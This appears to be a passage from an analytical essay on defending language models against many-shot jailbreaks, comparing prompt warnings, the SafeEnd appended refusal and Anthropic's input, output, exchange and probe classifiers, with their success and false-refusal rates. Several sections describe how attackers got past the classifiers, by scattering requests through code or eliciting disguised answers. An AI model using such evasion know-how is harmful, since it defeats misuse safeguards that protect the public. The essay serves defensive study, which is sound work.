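The case is strongest for a component that reads only the answer. It never sees the harmful examples in the prompt, so it cannot learn from them. It only has to decide whether the answer is, say, a recipe for a nerve agent, and it can do that without knowing how the model came to write it. The slope of the main model's power law then matters much less, and the model can keep all of its in-context learning. A component that reads the prompt sees the examples, but its developers train it to classify text rather than continue the dialogue, so hundreds of harmful answers should make it more likely to flag the prompt.

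Developers can alter the prompt before it reaches the model, or use a classifier to check either the prompt or the answer. Only the classifiers take the decision away from the main model. If the developer merely alters the prompt, the decision still depends on how the same model responds to the attacker's examples and whatever the developer added.

### Altering the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences against an attack with 205 shots and a final request from their deception category. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals to the start of the prompt cut this only to 54%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

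The 2% is therefore the effect of a warning, not of a classifier. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness. A warning that makes a model less likely to follow long lists of examples could also worsen its answers to the prompts that people buy long windows for.

The position of the added text may matter a lot. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, from May 2026, proposes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's question. The example is a request for help getting around security checks, followed by a refusal. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 58% of the time when this example was at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it was in the middle of the attacker's examples, and 4.2% when it was at the end. This could explain why Anthropic's refusals, which were placed only at the start, did so little.

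SafeEnd's designers describe the attack as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Each harmful example alters the model's internal activations roughly as one step of training on that example would, but the weights stay the same and the effect ends with the prompt. To look for this, the researchers followed the activations for a fixed harmful question in two small models while they increased the number of shots from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily out of the region typical of harmful questions and into the region typical of harmless ones. SafeEnd is supposed to push them back:

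ΔZ ≈ ΔZ_harm + ΔZ_safe

Here ΔZ is the total shift in the question's activations, ΔZ_harm is the part due to the attacker's examples, and ΔZ_safe is the part due to the added refusal. On this account, one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region, so a refusal shifts the activations strongly in one direction.

The theory is weaker than the measurements. Its formula for ΔZ_harm averages over the examples instead of summing them, so it does not explain why more shots should have a larger effect. These models also process text from left to right, so an example placed after the question can influence what the model writes next but cannot change the question's activations. SafeEnd may still work, but the theory is a poor basis for predicting how it would behave on much longer prompts.

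The measured success rates on HarmBench fell to similar levels in all four models:

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper reports the attack success rates without the defense inconsistently. Its table lists them all as 32-shot results, but in the text Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen rose from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The table may have used each model's highest rate, which would exaggerate the improvement at 32 shots. In separate runs with up to 256 shots, SafeEnd kept the success rate at about 4% or lower on Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

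The side effects were small. Llama's average score on seven tests of usefulness, two of them with long inputs, fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful rose from 9% to 9.2%. The researchers also tried two training defences, MTSA and MUSE. The attack still succeeded 28% and 25% of the time, respectively, and the usefulness score fell to 31.3 and 32.1. MUSE also raised refusals of the harmless questions to 28%. But both methods train a model to handle harmful multi-turn conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning on many-shot attacks, a defence that Ackerman and Panickssery had found effective.

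None of the attacks in the study was designed to beat SafeEnd. Two of them adapt to the model's replies, and SafeEnd reduced the success rates of both to 0%, but adapting to replies is different from knowing the defence in advance. The added example is public and always the same, so a serious attacker would know it. The paper leaves tests against more adaptive attackers to future work.

### Classifying the prompt and the answer

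Anthropic's main work on classifiers began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the system should allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what it should block, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds, and software then translates, rewords and combines them with known jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tune two classifiers on the resulting text.

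The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

In tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

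Anthropic had also offered rewards to outsiders who could break an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a single method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for everyday use.

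Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking and that no successful attack on the prototype used the technique. But they report no separate success rate for many-shot attacks and did not vary the number of shots. The participants knew how the system worked and mostly succeeded by exploiting how Anthropic graded the answers. Many-shot jailbreaking was evidently not the easiest way to win a reward, but this is weaker evidence that the classifier stops it than a test at increasing lengths would be.

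### How attackers got around the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as computer code, and the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language, which looked innocent to an output classifier that had not seen the prompt. Keeping the prompt from an output classifier therefore protects it from the attacker's examples but also withholds information it sometimes needs.

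An attacker who uses disguise to get past the classifiers may also get worse answers from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack of this sort and 49% under another, so some disguises seem to do much less damage than others.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities. But its input includes the attacker's examples, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether a long series of them can cause it to misclassify the exchange.

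The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team split the work into stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from activations the main model has already computed. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Running cost, relative to the earlier pair | Share of real traffic refused |
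|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that draws out reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. The 5.1 in the last row comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for two classifiers in stages, that many attempts would be expected to produce 1.7 vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be chance. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

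Many-shot attacks might mislead the probe if their harmful examples shift the model's activations towards the harmless region, as the SafeEnd researchers saw in two small models. The shift might make no difference, since the probe draws on every layer of the model and keeps checking as the model writes its answer. The published tests do not settle this. For the main analysis of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, enough for about 66 shots of 300 tokens each but only a fiftieth of a million-token window.

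Anthropic itself no longer considers its filters good enough for its newest models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. They were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in the words that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. (The six-week delay is a separate decision about training the next model, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.)

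The pause concerns misuse in general, so it isn't evidence that many-shot attacks in particular get through. It does show that a developer may have to judge the same filter more strictly as the model improves, because even a rare failure matters a great deal once the model can guide someone through making a weapon.

### A moderation team's prompt

Suppose the moderation team mentioned earlier gives a model 400 labelled messages and then a new one to classify. This is a legitimate use of a long window, but the prompt resembles a many-shot attack because it contains hundreds of harmful texts, each followed by a reply. The difference is that these replies are labels rather than harmful answers.

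A classifier that judges the prompt has to recognise this difference. Developers can train it to do so by including moderation work in the list of permitted content, and Sharma and colleagues found such a list essential for limiting false alarms. Without this training, the classifier may well block the team.

An output classifier has a much easier job, because it checks only a word or two, such as "harassment", and has no reason to block them. The main model has still learned from all 400 examples. A developer can therefore have a model that keeps learning from harmful material while the system as a whole withholds harmful answers, which the pessimists say is impossible.

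Altering the prompt is riskier in this case, because a warning or a refusal at the end might lead the model to decline to label the message. The SafeEnd study tested for over-refusal with ordinary harmless questions, not with hundreds of labelled harmful ones.

The case becomes harder if the team asks the model to write new abusive messages for testing its own filter. The answer is then harmful, and it may be identical to what an attacker wanted. No classifier can tell from the text alone whether the request came from the team or an attacker. The developer must either refuse the team or exempt approved customers, and an exemption would also apply to anyone who stole an approved account.

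Anthropic's published classifiers would probably not flag any of this, because they are built to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also would not stop a many-shot attack that makes a model insult its users or help with fraud. A developer could write a constitution for those harms, but abuse and deception come up much more often in ordinary conversation than nerve agents, so the resulting classifiers might not have the same low refusal rates.

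### False alarms, long prompts and downloaded models

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests, some of them justified. The mistaken refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could therefore find a system irritating even though its average refusal rate is very low.

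Long prompts take more computation to check. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier had to process about 32 times as much text as the output classifier. With a million-token prompt and a 600-token answer, it would have to process more than 1,600 times as much.

A probe avoids most of this computation by reusing the main model's calculations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But if the probe flags an exchange, the separate classifier still has to classify the whole exchange, including the very long prompt.

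Some long prompts contain little for an input classifier to detect. Kim and colleagues showed that harmless text alone can weaken refusals in some models, and the only suspicious part of such a prompt is the request at the end. An output classifier checks the model's answer instead, and a harmful answer looks the same whether the attacker used harmful examples or harmless filler.

Output classifiers judge an answer while the model is still writing it, so part of a harmful answer may reach the user before they stop it. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and found that in about 1.2% of them, harmful information got out before the system stopped the answer. They tested only a chatbot with set questions, so it is unclear how well the method works for an AI agent, which can also do harm through its actions.

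Like the removal of role tags, all these safeguards fail if the attacker can download the model and run it without them. The two models most vulnerable to many-shot attacks in the SafeEnd study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are both free to download.

For such models, protection has to be in the weights. Developers can use safety training, though users can undo it. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data, since no number of shots can elicit a recipe that the model never learned and cannot work out. Sharma and colleagues consider data filtering less flexible than classifiers, which a developer can retrain when a new threat appears.
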